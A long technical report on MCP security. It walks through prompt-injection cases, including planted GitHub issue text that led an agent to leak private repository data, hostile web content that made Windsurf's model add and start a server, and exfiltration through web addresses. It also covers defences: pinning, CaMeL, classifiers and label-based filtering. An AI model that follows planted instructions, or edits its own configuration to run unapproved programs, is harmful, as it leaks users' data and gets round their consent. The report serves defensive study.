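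A host can pin a tool definition by storing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. It then compares the hash whenever the server sends its list of tools. The hash should also cover the input schema, since the model reads the argument descriptions too. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, the scanner MCP-Scan already supports pinning for trusted tools.

Pinning would have caught the change in the WhatsApp demonstration. However, legitimate updates also cause prompts, though a host could make these quicker to read by showing only what has changed. For its public directory, OpenAI checks the changes itself, so users do not see these prompts.

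Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that checks tool descriptions for encoded text, unusual length and phrases that resemble instructions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. It also flagged nine of 125 descriptions from public servers, six of them because they properly told the model to use a related tool instead. Malicious instructions are hard to detect automatically because legitimate descriptions have to instruct the model too. Scanning takes little enough effort to be worth doing, but a host that relied on it alone would have let more than half of these attacks through.

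A digital signature lets a host verify who published a tool definition and that nobody has altered it since. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists ETDI, a proposal that combines verified identity with fixed, numbered versions of each definition. This would prevent an outsider from impersonating a known publisher or quietly replacing an approved version.

A signature can't show that the publisher is honest. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a correctly signed tool that did its job but also leaked data from earlier calls. They ran it under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files and internet addresses a tool can reach. The tool still leaked data in all three trials of each configuration, because it hid the data in requests to an allowed address.

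Aun and colleagues propose running each call in temporary copies of the tool, which receive only the data their destination is allowed to receive. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs. Their method limits what hostile code can reveal, but it wouldn't have stopped the WhatsApp attack, in which a non-malicious server sent the data specified in the model's request.

All four defences in the table examine one server's definitions at a time, so none deals directly with interference between servers. A host could reduce that risk by loading only the servers a task needs. It could also check the values in each call. For example, limiting the mail tool to addresses the user has typed would prevent a poisoned description from any server from redirecting Maria's email.

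### Who should do the checking

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these problems to four organisations, and all four declined to treat the problems as flaws in their own software.

LangChain replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server sends it and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft pointed out that an attacker must already control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expected users to vet outside servers themselves but agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

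These replies are reasonable for a developer who connects only their own servers, but less convincing when people install servers written by strangers, as they ordinarily do with MCP. A user who trusts such a server to provide a fact of the day hasn't agreed to let it redirect their WhatsApp messages.

In response to a report about changed tool definitions, the maintainers of MCP's official software kit wrote that hosts should guard against rug pulls by reviewing each tool call, and not by relying on a change notice that a hostile server could withhold. They are right not to rely on the notification, but a host that pins definitions can detect changes without one by comparing new definitions with the pinned ones. Reviewing calls is still necessary because pinning can't help with a tool that was hostile from the start.

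The application's developer has to do most of the work. A developer who chose one of these frameworks for its MCP support could easily assume that it included such checks.

### The four questions

The server's author writes the tool definitions and can change them after the user has approved them. A hostile author can mislead the model just by getting a definition loaded, because the model can follow instructions in it without ever calling the tool.

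A poisoned tool description can influence which tool the model chooses and what it puts in the arguments. If the user asks the model to send a message and the model changes only the recipient, the choice of tool looks normal.

The harmful call often uses permissions that the user gave to a different server. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the hostile server had no access to the user's account, so removing its permissions would not have helped, though disconnecting it would have.

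The user is supposed to notice a bad call at the consent prompt, but this works only if the host shows the whole call and the user recognises what is wrong with it. A host that pins tool definitions can detect a changed description earlier, and one that checks recipients can stop a redirected message without relying on the user. If the server returns false data, such as the wrong opening hours, the call and the description are both correct, so the user would have to compare the answer with another source to find the error.

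## The GitHub server case, where trusted tools carried hostile text

A non-malicious server can expose a user's data by returning exactly what the user asked for. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes how text written by a stranger led an agent to publish private data through GitHub's official MCP server.

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Outsiders can post issues, such as bug reports, on a public repository. A pull request proposes a change to the code, and everyone can read it if the repository is public.

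The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple game. They connected it to Claude Desktop through GitHub's server and planted hostile text in an issue on the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, Claude Opus 4 read the text, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a public pull request. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

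Every component worked as designed. The server returned the issue as its author wrote it, and the client passed on valid calls. The credentials covered the private repositories because the user had connected the whole account. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, also reports that the demonstration didn't use a bug in the server. The tool definitions were accurate, so a host that scanned, pinned or verified them would have found nothing wrong.

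As in Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT plugins, the assumption that failed was that a request made with the user's credentials expressed the user's wishes. The user was entitled to read the private repositories and to publish in the public one, so GitHub's permission checks gave no grounds for refusing either request. The agent was the confused deputy, and the attacker needed only permission to post an issue.

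Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session and offered software to enforce the rule. The software sits between the agent and the server and blocks any call that names a different repository from earlier calls. This would have blocked the first attempt to read a private repository. It would also stop a developer from using the agent to copy a fix from one project to another. The rule checks only GitHub calls, so it wouldn't prevent an agent from putting the contents of a mailbox into a pull request. A user could get much of the same protection from an access token that covers a single repository, but would need a different token for each project.

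### What GitHub changed

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing only its server. GitHub has since made several changes that reduce the risk but do not remove it.

In August 2025, GitHub introduced scanning for passwords, keys and other secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). This scanning is now on by default for those repositories. Scanners can find many credentials by their format, but a salary or a plan to move abroad has no standard format, so scanning would probably have missed the data in the demonstration.

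In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter that removes invisible characters, hidden HTML and undisplayed text in code blocks, so the model's input is closer to what a person sees on the page. The filter doesn't remove hostile instructions written in visible text.

The same release introduced lockdown mode, which users have to turn on. In public repositories, it hides from the agent any content written by people without push access (permission to change the code). The server returns an error if the agent requests an outsider's issue, and it removes outsiders' comments from the discussions the agent reads.

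Lockdown mode would have stopped the demonstration, but only by withholding the issue that the user had asked the agent to read. Public projects accept issues in large part to get reports from outsiders. GitHub acknowledges that some agents, such as those that sort issues or detect spam, need lockdown mode off, and recommends other controls on what they can do.

GitHub also began letting users load individual tools instead of whole groups. It presented this mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, but the change also has a security benefit, because an agent that only needs to summarise issues can run without any tool for creating pull requests.

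A similar leak occurred in July 2026 in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer feature that runs agents automatically on repository tasks. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that researchers at Noma Security extracted private data by posting one issue in a public repository. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) adds that the workflow was misconfigured.

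The feature already had strong isolation. In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) described how each agent runs in a container behind a firewall and reaches MCP servers only through a trusted gateway. But GitHub also warned that a misled agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. A firewall can't prevent that if the agent's job requires it to write to GitHub.

### The lethal trifecta

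Three weeks after Invariant Labs published its demonstration, Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) used it to illustrate his rule that an agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, read untrusted content and send information out. GitHub's server provided all three abilities by itself, since it could read private repositories, read strangers' issues and create public pull requests.

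The combination is harder to notice when its parts come from different tools. Suppose the library assistant can search the web and open pages, and its user adds a mail tool so it can check whether a reserved book is ready. As a precaution, the user chooses a mail tool that can read messages but not send them.

| Tools connected | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
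| Search and page reading | None, apart from what the user types | Web pages | The addresses of pages it opens |
| Mail reading | The mailbox | Emails from anyone | None |
| Both | The mailbox | Web pages and emails | The addresses of pages it opens |

A misled assistant might give the wrong opening hours if it has only the web tools, or leave an important message out of a summary if it has only the mail tool. If it has both, a stranger's email could lead it to open a web address that contains part of a private letter, and whoever runs that site would receive the text. As in Rehberger's attack, asking the user to approve only changes wouldn't help, because the web and mail tools only read data.

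The "None" in the table also depends on the host. Willison counts loading an image, or showing a link for the user to click, as ways to send data out. In May 2026, he described how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could load images from an outside site, and the requests for those images could carry the user's data.

Willison argues that an agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest part to remove without making the agent much less useful. Blocking it completely still takes care. Anthropic had limited Claude's page-reading tool to addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul used those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

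OpenAI's Lockdown Mode also limits where the agent can send data. GitHub's lockdown mode removes untrusted content but doesn't restrict outbound data. A user who turned on one expecting it to work like the other would have the wrong protection.

The rule is a good test for data theft but not for other kinds of harm. Planted text could make an agent delete a repository without any private data leaving the account. The rule is also hard for users to apply, because they have to know everything each tool can read and everywhere it can send data.

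### How often people catch a bad call

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the user in the demonstration could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls. The best published figures on this habit cover approvals for actions such as running commands in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. By then, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either turned them off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an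 earlier Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose as they gained experience.

Most of the commands a coding agent proposes are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task. At some point, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

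The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was promoting an automatic alternative. Even so, the command was obviously dangerous, and a real attacker would try to make a call look routine. The decline over a session suggests that asking more often makes each answer less reliable.

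Users paid more attention when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, and rejected 39% of plans. Some of those users probably just wanted a different approach. Still, one question about what the agent intends to do might be more useful to a host than 50 about individual commands. The kind of question matters too, because most people can recognise a stranger's address in an email to Maria, but far fewer can judge an unfamiliar shell command.

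### Replacing the user with a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of this reviewing to another model, a classifier that checks risky actions before they run. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on August 14, 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations, so text planted in a GitHub issue can't reach it directly. In the demonstration, it would have received a user's question about open issues, followed by the agent's calls to read private repositories and create a public pull request. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about any it finds.

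In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did less well at catching cases where Claude exceeds its instructions while trying to help, and Anthropic found that it missed 17% of 52 real examples from inside the company. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

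Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same generation of models without safeguards, so the classifier had very little to catch. Results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are better evidence that an automatic reviewer helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's reviewer on.

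Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he points out that 11% of the harmful commands in the main experiment would still have run, and he wants more independent evidence. Auto mode is a reasonable choice for someone who would otherwise click through every prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

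A classifier is also a model, and it can be wrong. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead limits what a misled model can do. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models.

The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no tool results. It writes a short program containing every call the task might need. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and passes values from one step to the next. For the library request, a simplified program might look like this:

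```python
page = search("city library opening hours Saturday")
hours = extract(page, "Saturday opening hours")
send_mail(
    to="maria@example.org",
    subject="Library hours",
    body=hours
)
```

Text planted on the library's page can change `hours`, so Maria might still go when the library is closed. But it can't change the recipient or add another call, because the program was complete before either model read the page. In the GitHub case, a plan to list and summarise the open issues would contain no step that reads a private repository.

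A fixed plan isn't always enough. If the user asks the assistant to email the branch manager named on the library's website, the address has to come from the page, and an attacker who controls the page can choose it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL handles this by labeling every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy that checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. A policy might block a call that would send private data to an address taken from a web page.

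*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox. A sandbox that permits outgoing email will also permit a plausible email full of confidential data, because it doesn't check where the contents came from. A policy that checks labels can block that email and allow others. However, someone has to set the policies, and a mistaken one could leak data or block ordinary work.

CaMeL also trusts the tool descriptions, since the planning model needs them to write the program. A poisoned description could therefore still influence the plan. CaMeL suits the GitHub case, in which legitimate tools returned malicious data, but a host that loads servers from unknown developers would also have to check those servers' tool definitions.

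### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original results as showing that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss of performance in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which tested CaMeL on systems where one agent delegates work to several others. For the security test, they adapted AgentDojo and ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement.

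| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. One agent copied text from a website into its instructions for another, whose planning model then treated the text as a request from its user. A developer makes the same mistake by pasting an incoming email into the user's message. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' own version, sends such text through a separate channel, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output.

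Peters-Gill and colleagues tested ordinary CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL on 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment. Ordinary CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

Most of the failures occurred because the program had to be complete before the agent saw any data. A normal agent that finds something unexpected can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the steps and alternatives already in its program. "Summarise the open issues" is easy to plan in advance, but "Fix the open issues" is much harder because the right actions depend on the contents of the issues, which strangers may have written.

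On this benchmark, CaMeL had a downside and no benefit for GPT-5.5, since no attack succeeded even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as general immunity, because stronger attacks adapted to the model might still succeed. CaMeL limits what an attack can do, however clever it is, at least if its interpreter works correctly. The current interpreter misses some indirect ways untrusted data can affect a value. The tests also ran without any data policies, so they measure the protection and downside of a fixed plan, not of the full design.

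Losing one task in seven or eight would probably be acceptable in an assistant that can make payments, though annoying in one that looks up library hours. A developer could also use CaMeL only for tasks that combine private data with a way to send it out.

Other designs try to reduce the method's drawbacks or extend it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which also tracks labels but uses a more flexible planner that hides selected information from the model. FIDES completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks with what its designers call a modest loss in usefulness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the fixed plan to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before seeing the screen, the planning model has to write loops and alternatives for whatever might appear on it.

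### Labels from GitHub and MCP

GitHub now uses part of this approach in its own product. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that labels each item an agent might read by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has approved it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from the project's owners and collaborators, then from other contributors. Its gateway removes anything below a chosen level before the model sees it.

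By default, GitHub shows agents in public repositories only merged code and content trusted at the level of owners and collaborators. A maintainer can admit an outsider's issue by labeling it, or by giving it a thumbs-up if they have set the system to accept one. Unlike someone approving commands, the maintainer reviews the text before it can mislead the model. But they might approve an issue as a useful bug report without considering how an agent would read it.

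The design also has labels for secrecy. An agent may write to a destination only if the destination has every secrecy label that the agent has:

*S*<sub>agent</sub> ⊆ *S*<sub>destination</sub>

To read a private repository, an agent must have that repository's label. A public repository doesn't have the label, so the rule would stop the agent from writing there. This would have prevented the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, even if the planted text had completely misled the model. However, GitHub Next says the system so far only tracks secrecy and doesn't enforce this rule, so integrity filtering can't yet prevent leaks between repositories.

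GitHub's gateway can interpret GitHub's data, but a general MCP host has no standard way to determine whether a tool result is private or came from a stranger. GitHub and OpenAI staff have proposed trust and sensitivity annotations in Specification Enhancement Proposal 1913 (SEP-1913), which would let servers mark how sensitive the data they return is and how far to trust it. A host could then track what had entered the conversation. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a policy that blocks tools with access to the outside world once a session has read private data.

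In the mail-and-search example, once the assistant had read the mailbox, the host would block it from opening web pages or ask the user first. This would sometimes interrupt harmless requests, such as checking a reservation and then looking up the library's hours. The user could avoid the interruption by asking about the hours in a new conversation.

As with the existing hints, a dishonest server could provide false information, so the proposal is more useful for honest servers like GitHub's, which can identify private repositories and the author of each issue. The proposal, SEP-1913, is still a draft. The interest group discussing it can make recommendations, but changes to the Model Context Protocol specification go through a separate process. Until there is a standard, each host has to work out for itself which results are private.

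### The four questions

GitHub writes the tool definitions, and in this case they were accurate. Someone who could post an issue wrote the hostile text, which arrived in a tool result. Carefully checking the server before installing it would not have made a user safer.

The model chose the calls, including the ones the stranger wanted. In CaMeL, a model also chooses the calls, but it must settle on a plan before any stranger's text can influence that plan.

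The calls ran on the user's authority, so the agent could read private repositories that the attacker's own account couldn't. The user had asked the agent to look at one public project, which required far less access than the agent had. A token limited to that project would have prevented the theft of private data from the other repositories.

The user was supposed to catch the attack at the consent prompt, but wouldn't have seen the prompt if they had already chosen "Always Allow". GitHub's server received the requests to read private data and publish it, but not the user's original message, so it couldn't distinguish a theft from a developer sharing their own work. The host had the message and both calls, and could have compared them before the pull request was opened. Opening it made the user's salary public, so reviewing it on GitHub was too late to prevent the leak.

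## The dispute over starting local servers by command

In the GitHub case, nothing went wrong until the model called a tool. A server on the user's machine can do harm earlier, because the host has to start it as a program before the two can exchange messages. In April 2026, OX Security argued that the way MCP starts these programs is a serious design flaw. Anthropic replied that this behaviour is expected.

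### Why the client has to start a program

In the Model Context Protocol's stdio transport, the client starts the server, writes requests to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output. The operating system normally connects these streams when one program starts another, so the client can't use them to reach a server that is already running.

A security advantage of this arrangement is that a server using stdio communicates only with the client that started it. Other programs or a web page in the user's browser may be able to reach a local server that listens on a network port. The official guidance therefore recommends stdio for local servers. An earlier specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), also recommended that clients support stdio whenever possible.

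The client starts a local server by running a command, which consists of a program's name and its arguments. The command usually comes from a configuration file. For the library assistant, the file might name Python as the program and give the location of the library's server code as the argument.

The server runs with the rights of the account that started it, which on a laptop is usually the user's own. The library's server could therefore read the user's documents and saved login keys, even if its only tool looks up opening hours. MCP's separation between servers limits what the client sends to each one, but not what a program can read from the disk. Only something outside the protocol, such as a container or the operating system's sandbox, can limit disk access.

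### What OX Security found

According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's research began with GPT Researcher, a tool that let people configure their own stdio servers. The researchers traced the problem they found there to MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to add MCP to their products.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes the same behaviour in the SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. The SDKs run whatever command the application gives them. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the application receives an error, but only after the command has run.

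This is harmless if the application's developer wrote the command, but dangerous if the product lets someone else supply or change it. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the affected products into four groups.

| Kind of product | Examples | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a screen for adding servers | LangFlow, LiteLLM, Bisheng | Anyone who can use the screen may run programs on the machine |
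| Applications that filter the command | Flowise, Upsonic | A permitted program can do only harmless things |
| Applications that show only remote servers as an option | Letta, DocsGPT | Nobody will request a local server if the screen doesn't offer one |
| Coding tools whose model can edit the configuration | Windsurf | A change to the configuration reflects the user's wishes |

LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, required no login, and OX found more than 915 copies of it on the public internet. Bisheng required a login, but anybody could register. OX also ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers.

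### How large the problem is

In its April announcement, OX Security reported more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, the company's later summary for security managers, gives the last figure as more than 200,000 exposed servers, which changes it from a maximum to a minimum.

The download figure is a poor measure of danger. Many applications built with the SDKs presumably run only commands that their developers wrote and that a stranger cannot change.

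Counts of CVEs, the numbered entries in a public catalogue of software flaws, are more informative because each one refers to a particular product. OX announced ten in April, but only nine were different because Bisheng and Jaaz were listed under the same number. The Hacker News (2026) also reported ten later that month, in a list that added Flowise. By August 2026, OX's advisory covered 17 products, 12 of them with their own CVE numbers.

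OX sells security software and told customers in its announcement that its products now detect this pattern, so it had a reason to present the problem as large. But other researchers had already reported related flaws in five products, including LibreChat, MCP Inspector and Cursor. The Cursor flaw let someone replace an approved command. There is therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but the largest estimates of its size come from OX alone.

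### The maintainers' position

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to OX, it called the way stdio starts programs a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking the input. On this view, the application decides what to run and the SDK only carries out that decision, much like the function for starting programs that most programming languages include.

Other projects gave similar answers. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical commentary, quotes the maintainers of FastMCP, a popular MCP library, as saying that "stdio transport spawns a subprocess by design". LangChain said the application's author was responsible for the checking. Google's Gemini CLI project defended the behaviour less, calling it a known issue with no fix planned in the near term.

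bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* summarises the main argument as one about flexibility. A universal standard has to work with servers written in any language and started in any way, so its designers avoid restricting what developers can run.

According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, the client and a stdio server may have equivalent privileges, and the SDK protects neither from the other. A malicious server can already run arbitrary code because the client has started it, and a malicious client already controls the server's process. Because "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", anyone who wants a server to run with fewer privileges has to enforce that limit themselves.

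Under the policy, the project still accepts some reports involving stdio, namely those about sandbox escapes, injection bugs in its own code, and problems that an attacker can also reach through a remote connection. The official guidance describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable", but warns about products in which a separate proxy starts servers on request. An attacker who takes over a web page that can send requests to the proxy may be able to run programs on the user's machine.

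This position is coherent, but the policy's published summary describes attacks between a client and a server. In OX's cases, the attacker is a third party who gets an honest client to start the wrong program. A developer could agree with the whole summary and still let strangers supply the command that the client runs.

SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic later updated its security guidance to recommend using MCP adapters "with caution". This advice is vague, and it would be more useful to tell developers that only people allowed to run programs on the machine should be able to influence the command that starts a local server.

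### What users must see before an installation

If a host offers one-click installation of local servers, Model Context Protocol requires it to show the exact command, including all arguments, identify it as potentially dangerous, and then let the user approve or cancel. The protocol only recommends running the server in a sandbox and warning the user that the server will have the same privileges as the client.

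The display rule is stricter than the rules for tool calls, where showing the inputs is only recommended. The difference makes sense because a running program can read files or contact the internet without a tool call.

Still, a command names a program without showing what it does. Someone installing the library's server would see "Python" and a file location. They could check that the command matched the library's instructions, but few people could check the code. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let a clearly dangerous command through, and installation commands usually look routine.

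The rule also works only if the person reading the prompt has the right to decide what runs on the machine. On an open LangFlow site, an attacker could add a server and approve their own command.

### Testing OX's proposals

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes two suggestions the company made to Anthropic. Developers could define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them, or the SDK could require a setting that marks the use of arbitrary commands as a "dangerous mode". OX also proposed that the SDKs themselves allow only certain commands.

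OX's own results are evidence against relying on a general list of permitted programs. Its researchers bypassed Flowise's list because some of the programs on it can start others. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), who run LiteLLM, describe the company's response to OX's report. LiteLLM now limits stdio commands to seven common launchers unless an operator adds more, and checks the command again just before starting the server. One of the seven is Python, which can run any code it is given. LiteLLM's other change, which restricts its screens for testing new servers to administrators, may therefore matter more. Dholakia and Jaffer also point out that an attacker had always needed a valid LiteLLM key.

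In a comment on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, a developer of agent software raised the related objection that an attacker who controls both the command and the server it starts can make the command look harmless and put the hostile code in the server.

OX's complaint that a command runs even when it doesn't start an MCP server is also weaker than it sounds. A client can't tell whether a program will behave as an MCP server until it starts the program and gets a reply. Checking first would require an outside record of which programs are genuine.

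A menu of complete, preset commands would work much better for web applications. The owner would write the whole command for the library's server, and users would see only the word "Library". But an application's developer can build this menu without changing MCP. The SDK can't enforce the menu on its own, because a command looks the same whether the developer wrote it or a stranger typed it.

Of OX's suggestions, Anthropic had the least reason to reject the "dangerous mode" setting. Developers could still turn it on without thinking, and it could break existing applications until their developers updated them. However, it would put a warning in the code where the developer makes the decision, and reviewers could search for it.

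Calling stdio a protocol defect goes too far, because the damage happens before the client and server exchange an MCP message, and a correct application can use the same SDK safely. Application developers are responsible for that safe use, but many don't seem to have known they had accepted this responsibility. Letta and DocsGPT omitted local servers from their interfaces but still accepted requests to start them, probably through an oversight. Flowise's developers knew about the risk but underestimated it.

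OX told The Hacker News that "shifting responsibility to implementers does not transfer the risk". That is a fair criticism of the documentation and the SDKs' design, although each application still has to decide who may start a program. MCP now belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, but Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic still maintains the official SDKs. Anthropic could therefore make the warning clearer without waiting for a new version of the protocol.

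### Why installing a server isn't always like installing an app

People often install software from strangers, and much of it runs with the user's own permissions. People don't consider an operating system defective for running an installer the user chose. Someone who downloads the library's server from the library's website and adds it to their assistant takes much the same risk.

The comparison holds only if a person chose the program. In a coding tool, a misled model may choose it instead. OX demonstrated this with Windsurf, a code editor whose model could edit its own MCP configuration. Hostile web content led the model to add a server, and Windsurf started it without asking the user. OX's August advisory still listed all versions of Windsurf as affected.

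OX calls the attack "zero-click", although the user in its demonstration had first copied a prompt from the attacker's website. OX applies the term to Cursor as well in one part of its announcement, but limits it to Windsurf in another.

A change to the configuration file looks like any of the text edits that coding agents make constantly, but it causes a new program to run with the user's rights. If a host requires approval for commands but lets its model edit this file freely, the model can use the file to run a command without that approval.

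Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot prompt the user at least once before the edit, so under their vendors' standards the behaviour isn't a vulnerability. OX objects that users may approve the edit without knowing what the new entry will do. The objection is strongest when the prompt mentions only changing a file, because agreeing to that is different from agreeing to run a program. OX credits Copilot with showing an explicit warning.

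Hosts could address this by applying the one-click rule to every new or altered entry, whether a person or a model wrote it. They would show the full command before starting the server. They could also keep the configuration somewhere the model can't write, which would be safer for people who approve most prompts automatically. Neither measure would require changing the protocol.

### A different mistake in mcp-remote

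JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes an ordinary bug in this area, CVE-2025-6514, which the software company rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. The mcp-remote program lets a host that supports only local servers connect to a remote one. The host starts mcp-remote on the user's machine, and mcp-remote passes messages between the host and the remote server.

If the remote server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that address for the user. Because mcp-remote did not check that this was an ordinary web address, a malicious server could send a value that made the user's machine run a program. On Windows, the attacker had full control over the command. On macOS and Linux, JFrog showed only that an attacker could start programs with limited control over their settings.

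The server didn't have to be malicious from the start. If the user connected without encryption, someone on the same network could impersonate it.

Here, the user had agreed to contact a remote server but not to run any code from it. Showing the user the startup command wouldn't have helped, because it contained nothing malicious. It started mcp-remote and gave it the server's address, and the hostile value arrived later. Limiting users to a vetted list of commands wouldn't have helped either if the list included mcp-remote.

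Nobody argued that this behaviour was intended. Glen Maddern, the main maintainer, fixed it promptly in version 0.1.16. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) listed no exploitation when JFrog published its findings in July. MCP's guidance now requires clients to accept only web addresses for login pages and forbids them from opening those addresses through a command shell.

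The two cases need different remedies. A client loses nothing useful by rejecting login addresses that aren't web addresses, but it can't reject every command that starts a program, because local servers depend on such commands.

### The four questions

In these cases, the harm can occur before the model has read any of the tool definitions that the server's author writes. The startup command can cause it, or in mcp-remote's case the login address. The command may come from the user, a visitor to a web application or a misled model.

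The host starts the program listed in its configuration entry, even if no tool on the new server is called. Anyone who can change that entry can therefore choose what the host runs. In Windsurf's case, the model edited the configuration file, and the host then started the program.

The program runs with the permissions of the account that started it. On a laptop, it can usually do everything the user can. On a web platform, it may also have access to the company's keys and other customers' data. Some companies told OX that they already run such programs inside containers. OX accepts that this can protect other users' data, but points out that an attacker could still use the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

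A misled model is involved only in the coding tools, where the user is supposed to notice the change at a prompt. The web applications have to check whether the person adding a server is allowed to run programs on the machine. For mcp-remote, the client had to check the address before opening it, since the user would have expected only a login page.

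## Remote servers, access tokens and the callers they trust

A local server gets its rights from the account that starts it. A remote server runs on someone else's computer and may receive requests from anyone on the internet, so it has to establish who is calling and what that person has allowed. The security company Censys found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April 2026, according to a scan cited in Kale (2026), *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*.

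MCP makes authorization optional, since a server that only provides library hours has little need to identify its callers. Servers that use authorization follow OAuth, the standard through which ChatGPT plugins linked accounts.

### How a client gets a token

An access token lets its holder act for a user at a specified service, within a scope that lists the permitted kinds of action, such as reserving books. In OAuth, a program called an authorization server issues these tokens. It is in effect a login service, and a company other than the MCP server's operator may run it.

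If the user asks the assistant to reserve a book and the library requires a login, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The library's server refuses it and replies with the location of a document about itself.
2. That document names the login service whose tokens the server accepts. The client fetches the login service's own description, which lists the addresses for signing in and for collecting tokens.
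3. The client invents a secret and opens the login page in the user's browser. It tells the login service which server it wants to use and with what scope, and sends a scrambled version of the secret.
4. The user signs in and approves the request. The login service sends the browser back to the client with a code.
5. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. Someone who had intercepted the code couldn't do this, because they wouldn't have the secret.
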